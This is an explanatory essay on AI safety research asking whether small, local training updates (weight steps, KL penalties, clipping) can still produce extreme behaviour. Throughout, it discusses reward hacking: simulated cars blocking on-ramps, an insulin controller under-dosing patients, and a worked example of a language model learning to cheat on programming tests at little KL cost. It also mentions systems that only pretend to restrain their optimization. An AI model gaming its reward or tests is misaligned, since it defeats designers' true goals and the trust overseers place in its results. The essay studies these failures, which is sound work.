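# Can Small Changes in an AI Model's Weights or Policy Produce Extreme Behavior and Outcomes?

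## Four distances: weights, outputs, visited states and outcomes

Developers train modern AI systems by making many very small adjustments to the numbers inside them, called weights. In the later stages they often add a penalty that grows as the system's behavior departs from that of an earlier version. Some AI safety researchers infer that such a system is unlikely to do anything very different from what its developers saw in training. Others answer that a small change to the weights, or to the probability of each action, can still lead to very different behavior and results in the world. They disagree partly about whether to measure a change in the model's weights, its outputs, the situations it gets into, or what finally happens to people. A change that is small by one of these measures can be large by the next.

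### Training, policies and rewards

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts. Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, works through a toy network with ten weights. The network multiplies three input numbers by six of the weights, adds the products into two sums, and replaces any negative sum with zero. It then repeats these steps with the other four weights to give two outputs. Large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, work on the same principle with far more weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists open models with about a trillion. A list of all the weights in a network is a point in "weight space", which has one dimension per weight.

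Gradient descent is the usual way to find good weights. It calculates how slightly increasing each weight would change the network's score on the current batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that helps, and repeats. This makes it a local optimizer, a procedure that improves its current solution in small steps. Argmax search instead examines every option and takes the highest scorer, however unusual it is. Cotra gives the example of listing every possible tic-tac-toe strategy and playing them all against each other, but nobody can test every setting of a billion weights this way.

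Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, without showing it correct answers to copy. Lambert explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It starts out roughly random, and training raises the probability of actions that lead to more reward.

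For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to possible next tokens. Training here starts from a model that already writes well, so developers have something to lose. They commonly keep a frozen copy of it, the reference policy, and maximize

reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy),

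where a larger β holds the model closer to the copy.

The score that training maximizes, called the proxy reward, is seldom exactly what the designers want, called the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars earned reward for the average speed of all vehicles, while the true aim was short journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. This is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

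Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in language-model training is the reference policy. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes scores that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

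### The four distances

Another of their simulations is of an automatic insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of the insulin. A simplified version of this case shows how the four distances differ. Suppose doctors trust an existing controller, and training on the proxy turns it into a new one that gives slightly less insulin at each decision.

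The distance between the two controllers' weights is usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. Slightly reducing the few weights that set the dose could lower every dose by a few percent, so the old and new controllers may be very close in weight space.

However, weight distance is a poor guide even to what a network computes. If we multiply the weights leading into one of the inner sums in Cotra's toy network by 1,000 and divide the weights leading out of it by 1,000, the outputs stay exactly the same, but the network is now far from where it started in weight space. It is also more sensitive to small changes in those outgoing weights. An outgoing weight of 2 becomes 0.002, so adding 0.002 to it now doubles its contribution, where before it would have changed that contribution by only 0.1%.

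*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) uses the term "neutral space" for all the weight settings that give the same function. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found a similar pattern in the ordinary training of a network from three random starting points. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs began close together and developed in similar ways.

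The second distance compares outputs directly. For policies, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same options it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

in units called nats. Suppose that at a certain glucose reading the old controller gives the full dose with probability 0.9 and a reduced dose with probability 0.1, and that for the new controller the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), which is −0.094 + 0.139, or about 0.044 nats. Measured the other way round, from the old policy to the new, it is about 0.037. A true distance would be the same in both directions, and Lambert notes that practitioners say "KL distance" only for convenience. The training penalty normally uses the first direction, which charges heavily for probability placed where the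 reference policy had almost none. If the new controller sometimes gave a dose that the old one never gave, the divergence would be infinite.

A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per step or total, and which inputs it was measured on. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so 0.044 nats per decision adds up to nearly 13 nats a day. In language-model training, the KL penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so a model can match its reference on those prompts and still differ from it on others.

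Output distance seems to track changes in ability better than weight distance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further only on telling odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence from the original network to the retrained one, measured on the digit task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Three measures of the size of the weight change accounted for between 34 and 58 percent. The network sometimes forgot a good deal after a small weight change and nothing after a large one. In language models, KL accounted for 71 percent of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link of the same kind on one dataset, but on a second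 the relation was often reversed. It had only six data points for each pairing of model and task, so it justifies some caution about KL as a predictor but does not show that KL predicts poorly.

A policy's actions also change what it faces next, and the third distance takes this into account. It compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states (or of states and actions) that two policies visit over time. Laidlaw and colleagues define the occupancy of a state s and action a as

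μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a}].

The occupancy of a state s and action a is a weighted count of the time steps t at which the policy is in s and takes a. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight, and the counts are scaled so that all the occupancies add up to 1. For the insulin controller, the occupancies are roughly the share of time that a patient spends at each glucose level, together with the doses given there.

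A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, so sugar that one dose fails to clear is still in the blood at the next reading. Doses that are slightly too small can therefore keep glucose high for long periods, as they did in the simulation. Conversely, a controller that split each dose into two halves given ten minutes apart would differ from the old one at nearly every decision but would hardly change the patient's glucose.

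For a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, output distance and occupancy distance are the same, because nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to diverge as developers trained models on long conversations and tool use.

The last distance is between outcomes in the world, and it can differ from all the others. A few hours at a dangerous glucose level are a tiny share of a year, but they can kill the patient. If an alarm sounds and a nurse adjusts the pump, however, even a large shift in glucose may leave the patient unwell for no more than an afternoon.

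There is no agreed way to measure this distance. *Low impact agency* (2023) sets out what a measure would need: a choice of which features of the world count, a baseline state to compare with, and a formula for the divergence from that baseline. All three are open to dispute. If every atom's position counts, any action has an enormous effect, so the features have to be coarse enough that a change in them matters to someone. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion, since the new controller does harm compared with the old one but may save the patient's life compared with no treatment. Choosing a formula requires deciding how a thousand patients being slightly worse off compares with one death.

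*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that impact measures need a notion of value, since a measure that treats good and bad effects alike discourages both. But the designers lacked a correct statement of value when they settled for a proxy reward. There is also a practical obstacle. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, in part because they require the state of the environment to be observable. Calling an outcome "extreme" is therefore a judgment, though in a simulation researchers can at least base it on a true reward that they wrote themselves.

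### Three meanings of "local"

People who call AI training "local" may mean that each update is a small step, that the finished weights lie near the starting weights, or that the finished model's outputs stay close to those of a reference policy. Readers can easily mistake an argument that establishes one of these claims for an argument about another.

Gradient descent changes a model's weights in small steps, and reinforcement learning often also limits how much the policy may change from one version to the next. *TROLL* (2025) enforces such a limit directly by pulling each token's probabilities back inside a KL boundary around the policy that generated the current batch. The more common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses clipping, which stops a token from contributing to further weight changes once its probability has moved by a set margin, often around 20 percent, in the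 favored direction.

*OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that clipping puts no hard bound on the size of a step, the change in the weights, the KL divergence or the drift that builds up over many updates. Because tokens share weights, an update that changes one token's probability also changes others, and later batches can continue the changes made by earlier ones. The policy that clipping compares against also changes, because each new batch comes from the latest policy. The frozen reference policy, by contrast, ties the model to its starting point.

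How far training moves a model's weights depends on whether the steps add up or cancel out. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Steps of equal size in the same direction would move the weights more than 8,000 times as far as one step, while steps in conflicting directions might leave them close to where they started.

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference policy, but not every developer uses one. Lambert reports that trainers of language models often take a single gradient step per batch, in which case clipping has no effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint. Many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty to let the model explore further. If a recipe takes one step per batch and also drops the penalty, the small size of the steps is nearly all that keeps the procedure local. The outputs may still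 stay fairly close to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their reinforcement learning still ended at a smaller KL divergence than training on fixed example answers did, because it reweights outputs that the model already produces. This is only a tendency of the method, and it doesn't limit how far the outputs can move.

### Three meanings of a "small" weight change

A change in the weights can be small in length, in rank, or in the number of weights it alters. Length is the straight-line distance described above. Changing one weight by 1 gives a length of 1, and so does changing a million weights by 0.001 each.

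A network stores most of its weights in matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and the rank of a change to a matrix is the number of independent rows needed to build that change. In a rank-one change, every row is a multiple of a single row. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original matrix and training only a low-rank addition to it. Rank is separate from the number of weights changed. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-one change can alter all million entries, while a change to only the thousand diagonal entries can have the highest possible rank, 1,000, and leave 99.9 percent of the matrix untouched.

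In real models too, an update can change a minority of the weights and still have nearly full rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were unchanged. In the four models whose rank they report, the changes averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum rank. Training on fixed example answers left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged.

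The number of weights that count as unchanged depends partly on the number format used to store them. These models used bfloat16, which has low precision. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding, and most single updates are smaller than that at the learning rates typical of reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically, but no weights remained unchanged.

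## The argument that local optimizers avoid extreme behavior, and the replies to it

The argument that training in small steps produces familiar behavior is largely a reply to an older worry that a powerful optimizer will achieve its goal by means nobody wanted. The post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the worry with a thought experiment about a device that makes chosen outcomes more likely. Someone in a wheelchair asks it to get their mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building, which satisfies the request.

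According to the post, failures like this were very common in the game-playing AI systems of the 2010s but are fairly rare in language models. The possible causes it gives are larger models, training on human writing, and changes in reinforcement learning methods. It examines the last of these by reviewing the methods in order. REINFORCE (1992) raised the probability of an action according to the reward that followed. The natural policy gradient (2001) measured the size of an update by how much it changed the action probabilities, because a small change to the weights can change those probabilities by any amount. Trust region policy optimization (2015) put a KL limit on each update, and PPO (2017) replaced that limit with clipping. Group relative policy optimization (2024) kept the clipping and added a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

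The post infers that a model trained in this way is less prone to surprising strategies. Suppose training rewards a model for carrying people out through the front door and penalizes it for leaving them inside. The model will generally not blow up the building, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. The post adds that the propensity for surprising strategies is lower but not zero. It also concedes that a small change in the probabilities of actions is not the same as a small change in the probabilities of outcomes, which is what people really want.

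Most of this history is about limits on a single update, which do not prevent drift over many updates. Only the penalty in the 2024 method ties a model to a known good base. The contrast with game-playing systems also cannot show that the limits prevent extreme behavior, because language models start out by imitating people, who rarely use extreme means to reach ordinary goals.

### The argument in steps

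In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner criticized the habit of modeling an advanced AI as an argmax search over plans. Such an agent would score every possible sequence of actions by its predicted results and carry out the one with the highest score. But any scoring rule makes errors, and picking the highest score favors plans whose scores are too high. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose all plans are equally good, and each score is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of three plans is then overrated by about 0.85 points on average, the best of a thousand by 3.2, and the best of a million by 4.9.

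Real errors can be far larger than that. Turner and Baker imagine a panel of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years judging how many diamonds a plan will produce. At least one possible plan would probably impair the judges' minds and make them return an enormous number. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible plans, and an exhaustive search would find the plan that fools the judges if there were one. Turner thinks designs of this kind are doomed, but also a poor model of real minds. Turner estimates that a person planning something considers at most about three plans.

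Turner separately argues that, in training methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this account, if a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens the robot's routines for finding and lifting trash. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, it has never been rewarded for doing so, and training doesn't push it toward seizing the button. Turner says in a footnote that "the refinements are local in parameter-space" and depend on the weights already in place.

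Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, used similar reasoning in 2023 to dispute Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI is nearly certain to end humanity. Yudkowsky pictures the possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replied that developers can reach only a thin slice of that sphere, because few learning methods work well and nearly all the training data comes from people. He pointed to a technique that confines training to 40 dimensions or fewer in a weight space of about 30 million dimensions. He also argued that training a system on an objective almost never makes the system want to maximize that objective, just as water settles where its gravitational energy is low but lakes do not dig out their own beds to sink further.

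None of these writers sets out a complete argument from locality. Their points combine into a chain like this:

1. Training changes the weights in small steps, so the finished weights lie near the starting weights.
2. Nearby weights give nearly the same action probabilities.
3. A policy with nearly the same action probabilities gets into the same kinds of situations and brings about the same kinds of outcomes.
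4. The strategies that an exhaustive search would pick are unlike anything the starting model does, so training does not reach them.

A KL penalty applies directly to the action probabilities, so it makes the first two steps of the argument unnecessary, but the third is still required.

Different links in the argument need different evidence. Researchers can test whether weights stay close by comparing released models before and after training. To test whether close weights mean close behavior, they can analyze mathematically how sensitive a network is to its weights, or fine-tune a model by training a very small addition to it and see how much its behavior changes. They can test the step from actions to outcomes with proofs and simulations of how small errors build up over an episode. They can also test the conclusion directly by checking whether reinforcement learning finds solutions that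 the starting model never produces in many attempts, or by looking for bizarre strategies in released systems. Finding such strategies would show that some link has failed, but not which one.

Turner and Pope offer arguments about what to expect, and some of these support weaker conclusions than they seem to. A limit of 40 dimensions restricts the directions in which training can move the weights, but not how far it can move them. Pope also acknowledges that ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights at once, is much less restricted.

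### How far small steps can go

One reply is that gradient descent reaches distant solutions anyway. Its proponents cite grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers who examined the insides of such networks found that the general solution had been growing from the start of training, in the same weights as the memorized answers. It had little influence on the outputs until it was nearly exact, and then accuracy on new examples rose from about zero to 100 percent. On this reading, the gradient pointed partly toward a distant solution all along, and thousands of small steps in a consistent direction reached it. Proponents admit that it is unclear how far this extends beyond small networks on simple tasks, but one clear case is enough to show that small steps do not guarantee gradual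 changes in behavior.

Turner makes a similar concession in the footnote, just before the remark about locality, by noting that gradient descent builds image classifiers from randomly chosen weights. Through a series of small steps, a network that could recognize nothing becomes able to tell a cat from a truck. A critic pressed the point by asking why, if training can only refine what a network already does, GPT-3 learned to process the meanings of words instead of stopping at statistical associations between them.

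Turner answered that training builds the computations that the task requires. A robot rewarded for getting through mazes has to distinguish walls from exits, or it will steer into walls. It has no comparable need to represent the computer register that stores its reward. This is a reasonable answer, but it no longer depends on the size of the steps. It depends on which computations the training data and rewards favor, and if they favor an extreme strategy, small steps can build that too.

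The argument from locality is stronger for the later stages of training, when the model already writes well and developers want to change it only a little. But a model that has learned from most of the internet can already describe fraud, sabotage and cheating on tests, so staying close to that model does not guarantee harmless conduct. Turner came to a related conclusion in 2025, writing that the original essay had overlooked language models, which can pick up thoughts about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. The essay had argued that an AI would have few such thoughts early in training, so training would have little to strengthen.

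### What a KL penalty charges for

A comment under *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It stops a model from producing gibberish, and a strong enough penalty makes everything the model writes sound natural. But the commenter thinks it does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still hack its reward while writing good paragraphs that lead up to the hack.

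Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that the reference model, when given a programming task, sets out to cheat on the tests in 1 percent of its answers, and that reinforcement learning raises this to 99 percent. Suppose also that once the model has decided whether to cheat, it writes exactly as the reference model would. The total KL divergence for an answer is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats.

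Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.0045 nats per token. If the trained model always writes a certain token where the reference model had given it a one-in-a-million chance, that token alone adds 13.8 nats. Turning occasional cheating into habitual cheating therefore adds about a third as many nats as that one token.

If a model always followed a plan that the reference model follows once in a billion answers, its KL divergence from the reference model would be only about 21 nats. The main protection against such a plan is that the model would almost never try it, and so would never collect the reward. This is the strongest part of the argument that local optimizers avoid extreme behavior, and it fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to reweight what a model already does. The protection is weaker if intermediate strategies lead up to the plan.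 A model that now cheats in mild ways may try bolder cheats fairly often, and if those earn more reward, training will make them common too.

The penalty that developers actually apply can also differ from the one in the formula. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports errors in a number of open-source projects and papers. Some of the code minimizes an estimate of the KL divergence directly, which generally gives the wrong gradient. Other code ignores the fact that a model chooses its tokens in sequence. An early token changes the text that the model continues from, and so affects how far its later choices depart from the reference. A correct gradient accounts for both the departure at that token and the later departures it leads to. Code that treats the tokens separately leaves out the effect on later departures, which is the part that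 matters for a plan.

Even correct code would not rule out extreme behavior, because KL divergence measures how unusual a plan is for the reference model, not whether the plan is harmful. The reference model can also change. If developers train a model in several stages and penalize each stage only for diverging from the previous one, every penalty can stay small while the model moves steadily away from the original.

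### Searching over weights and searching over plans

Turner's criticism of argmax does not support the argument from locality, because the two are about different searches. Gradient descent searches over weights during training, while a trained system may search over plans when someone uses it, with its weights fixed. Turner says explicitly that the criticism is of how a trained agent makes decisions, not of the use of a scoring rule in training. The small steps of gradient descent do not tell us how many plans the resulting system will consider, or how strange they will be.

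An example from research on meta-learning, in which systems learn how to learn, shows the difference. A slot machine has two arms, and only one pays. A simple network with no memory, trained by reinforcement learning, learns to pull the left arm every time. If the experimenter swaps the arms, it keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its weights. Suppose the experimenter instead uses the same method to train a network that has memory and receives its past rewards as input, and switches the arms from time to time during training. After a swap, this network loses perhaps five times and then changes arms, with no change to its weights. The training method only adjusts weights after rewards, but the network it produces can track evidence about the machine and choose the arm that is more likely to pay.

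Programmers can also add a search on top of a trained network. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, uses a network trained by gradient descent to guide a search through tens of thousands of positions before each move. With language models, a common method called best-of-n generates n answers to one question and returns the one that a separate reward model scores highest, which is an argmax search over those answers. Training the model in small steps doesn't limit n, and if the reward model has errors, a larger n makes it more likely that the returned answer scored highest because of one of them.

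A separate dispute is whether training makes networks develop an internal search. An influential argument is that it does, because training favors simple solutions, and a short procedure for finding good actions is simpler than a long list of them. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) replies that this argument measures simplicity by a program's length and ignores its running time. A network has a fixed computation budget, which the post illustrates as at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. Computation used to compare candidate actions is not available for better rules of thumb, so gradient descent should usually favor the rules. The post makes an exception for tasks with few patterns to exploit, such as solving random mazes.

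John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that this defines search too narrowly. Good human problem-solvers look at few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, yet they can solve a very wide range of problems. If the danger comes from that kind of general problem-solving, the number of candidates a system considers matters little. Reasoning models have also weakened the point about a fixed budget, because the limit applies to the computation behind a single token. When a model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, its budget grows with the length of its reasoning, so it can propose an approach, find a fault in it and try another.

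### Whether a narrow search is safe

Turner might still be right that capable systems will consider only a few plans. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under one of the essays that this would not in itself make the systems safer. A selection process has already narrowed billions of possible plans to two or three, and it may have done most of the optimizing. If that process favors something slightly different from what the designers wanted, all the remaining plans may share the fault, in which case choosing carefully among them will not help.

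Turner's main example was a parable about a mother who wants her child to work hard. One version of the child cares only about how she would rate each plan, and as it grows cleverer it finds plans that fool her. The other version cares about hard work itself, so it has no reason to look for such plans. Shah asked how the mother would instill exactly the right value. She might instead produce a child who likes a challenge, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, developers who want an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it would then pursue pictures as competently as it would have pursued diamonds.

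Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect, unlike a scoring rule for an argmax search. A person's love for their mother does not have to take one exactly correct form, and small changes to it need not lead to disaster. An agent that wants diamonds also has a reason to avoid plans that would fool its own judgment, since they would not produce diamonds, whereas an agent that wants a high score has every reason to seek them out. Shah did not accept that the difference was so sharp, because an agent making diamonds on an enormous scale would keep meeting borderline cases, such as a cheaper process that leaves impurities, and each could exploit some vagueness in what it counts as a diamond.

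In a similar exchange, a critic pointed out that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies, so even a modest search often runs into dangerous ideas. Turner accepted this as some evidence that such ideas are more common than the essays had assumed. Turner also denied having a method for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and said that the kind of agent the essays prefer would kill people if it had bad values. The two sides now disagree about how wrong a system's values can be before its planning turns the error into a disaster. The argument from locality does not answer that question, and neither side is relying on the size of the training steps.

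Another approach is to deliberately limit the search over plans. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) proposes an agent that optimizes only as hard as its knowledge of the goal justifies. In the simplest version, called a quantilizer, the agent ranks the policies that a model of human behavior might produce and picks at random from the top portion, so it is unlikely to choose the policy with the most inflated score. How small that portion can safely be depends on how accurately the agent has learned to judge outcomes. Gillen adds that fine-tuned language models already behave much like this, which supports the observation that they seldom do anything bizarre.

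Turner and Baker had doubted that anyone could say which starting distribution to use or where to set the threshold. Gillen proposes starting from a model that imitates people and deriving the threshold from a bound on the errors in the agent's estimate of the goal. But such bounds come from situations like those in the training data, and they give little information about situations the data never included. Gillen also warns that training for soft optimization could produce a system that only pretends to hold back, and that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes without restraint. Even without these problems, the limit would make a system much less capable until researchers found better ways to teach it what people value. Gillen expects developers to be tempted to bypass the limit.

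## The mathematics of a small step in the weights

The argument from locality assumes that nearby weights give nearly the same action probabilities. Whether they do depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. In a large network, a small step in most directions barely changes the outputs, but a step of the same length in a few directions changes them a great deal.

### Random and aligned steps

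Take a single number that a language model computes, such as the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token. The gradient of that number, g, lists how fast it rises as each weight increases. If δ lists the changes that a small training step makes to the d weights, then to first order

change in output ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The formula treats the slopes as constant over the step, so it becomes less accurate as the step gets longer.

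Suppose each of a model's d weights moves up or down by the same small amount ε, and the output's slope with respect to each weight has the same size, |g|. If a coin flip decides each weight's direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically changes by about ε|g|√d. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the output, the contributions add up to a change of ε|g|d. Both steps have length ε√d, but the second has √d times the effect.

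For a model with 10 billion weights, √d is 100,000. If ε is one millionth and |g| is one ten-thousandth, the random step changes the difference between the two scores by about 0.00001, too little to notice. The aligned step changes it by 1, which multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by about 2.7, although no weight has moved by more than a millionth. Real gradients are uneven across weights, which makes the difference between the two steps' effects smaller. If all the sensitivity lay in a million of the weights, the aligned step would have 1,000 times the effect of the random one, rather than 100,000 times.

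*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast in real language models by comparing random and worst-case changes of equal length.

Gradient descent picks the direction that improves the score on the current examples, so adding random noise to a model's weights is a poor guide to what a training step of the same length could do. The step's effect on behavior that the examples do not involve depends on how much that behavior's gradient overlaps with the training gradient. If the two are unrelated, the contributions of the individual weight changes mostly cancel, like heads and tails over many coin flips, which supports the argument from locality. But if the same weights support both kinds of behavior, training on one can change the other substantially.

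### Measuring a step by its effect on the policy

The KL divergence between the policies before and after a step has no first-order term. It is zero when the weights do not move and can never be negative, so its slope at that point must be zero. The first term that matters is the second-order one:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column per weight. Its entry for weights i and j is the product of the slopes of an output's log-probability with respect to those two weights, averaged over outputs drawn from the policy. *FAdam* (2024) derives the formula from a Taylor series, and *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) notes that the error shrinks with the cube of the step's length. Halving a small step therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter and the formula's error to about an eighth.

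The Fisher information matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. A step of length ℓ along one of them produces a KL divergence of about ½λℓ² nats between the old and new policies. If ℓ is 0.01 and λ is 10⁴, the divergence is 0.5 nats, a change in the policy large enough that the approximation starts to lose accuracy. If λ is 10⁻⁴, a step of the same length produces a divergence of 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, a hundred million times smaller.

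Theory gives reason to expect such a spread. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the eigenvalues for very wide networks with random weights. The average eigenvalue is inversely proportional to the network's width and the largest is proportional to it, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the ratio of the largest to the average. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed level grows no faster than the width, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Weight space is therefore flat in most directions and very steep in a few. The calculation covers simple fully connected networks before training, so it does not give the eigenvalues of a trained language model.

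KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of behavior. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) points out that the same shift in a distribution's average produces a larger divergence when the distribution is narrow. Suppose an insulin controller draws its doses from a normal distribution, and training raises the average dose by 0.1 units. If the standard deviation is 1 unit, the divergence is 0.005 nats. If the standard deviation is 0.01 units, the divergence is 50 nats, although the patient receives the same extra insulin on average.

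Natural-gradient methods use F to choose the step. According to *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method starts from a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies. Approximating the training loss L to first order and the penalty to second order gives

new weights = old weights − (1/λ′) F⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and λ′ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying by F⁻¹ shortens the step in directions where the policy is sensitive and lengthens it where the policy is not. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that the result depends little on how the designer chose to write the network's parameters, which is not true of ordinary gradient descent.

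For a model with 10 billion weights, F would have 10²⁰ entries, so developers need to approximate it. *FAdam* argues that Adam, a widely used optimizer, is already an approximate natural-gradient method that keeps only the diagonal of F. The diagonal records how sensitive the policy is to each weight separately. It leaves out how tiny changes to many weights can add up, which is why an aligned step can change the policy so much.

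*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. The limit is based on a proof that the new policy performs at least as well as an estimate made from the old policy, minus a constant times the largest divergence in any state. This guarantee applies to the reward measured in training, and it weakens as episodes get longer.

PPO's clipping takes less compute than measuring the full change in a model's behavior, but it often measures that change badly. It uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. The ratio is 100, so clipping applies, even though the probability has risen by less than 0.001. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80,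 the ratio is about 0.81, which is within the usual limits, yet the model now picks a different token 20% of the time, up from 1%.

Qi and colleagues tested whether training needs a trust region, a limit on how far the policy can move, when the learning rate is very low. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should have approached a perfect score. The methods without a trust region eventually collapsed. The collapse was caused by at most 0.5 percent of the updates, which cut the probability of a token in a poorly scoring answer by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates kept training stable, but blocking only cuts larger than 0.8 did not.

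### Large changes that leave behavior alone

Weights can also move a long way without changing what a network does, as when the toy network was rescaled by a factor of 1,000. The rescaling works because the inner units are ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying a unit's input by any positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this to build infinitely many weight settings that behave identically. For example, changing a unit's incoming and outgoing weights from 1 and 1 to 1,000 and 0.001 moves them a distance of about 999 but changes the network's behavior by zero nats.

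When rescaling shrinks the outgoing weight by a factor of 1,000, the weight's diagonal entry in F grows by a factor of a million, because the network is now more sensitive to that weight. A designer can therefore make the same network look flat or steep by choosing among equivalent weight settings.

Other flat directions depend on what the network has learned. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, describes the rescaling symmetry as fairly boring because it exists whatever the network has learned. Murfet is more interested in solutions that differ in how many directions they leave free. If the error near one solution depends on only eight of ten weights, the other two can take any nearby values without changing the error.

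Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, observed this kind of movement in a small agent, a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. Late in training, its policy was almost fixed, but several measures of the complexity of its weights kept falling, so the network was still reorganizing internally with little change in its behavior.

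The rescaling symmetry holds for every input, but other flat directions may be flat only on the sample of prompts researchers use to estimate F.

### Thresholds and accumulation

A training step that barely changes a system's probabilities can still change what the system does if it always takes the top-ranked option. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder, and its score for "yes" is 0.001 below its score for "no". A training step then raises the "yes" score by 0.002 relative to the "no" score. If these are the only options, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.49975 to 0.50025, and the KL divergence is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. An agent that samples from its probabilities will delete the folder about one more time in every 2,000 decisions. An agent that always picks the likelier token will switch from never deleting the folder to always deleting it.

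Measurement can also introduce a threshold. Chen and colleagues found sharp drops when they graded answers as right or wrong, but smooth curves when they used likelihoods.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a similar jump caused by a change in the reward rather than the weights. When two actions are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can make one strictly better and so switch the optimal policy entirely. This result applies to the exact optimum, which training in small steps may approach slowly or never reach.

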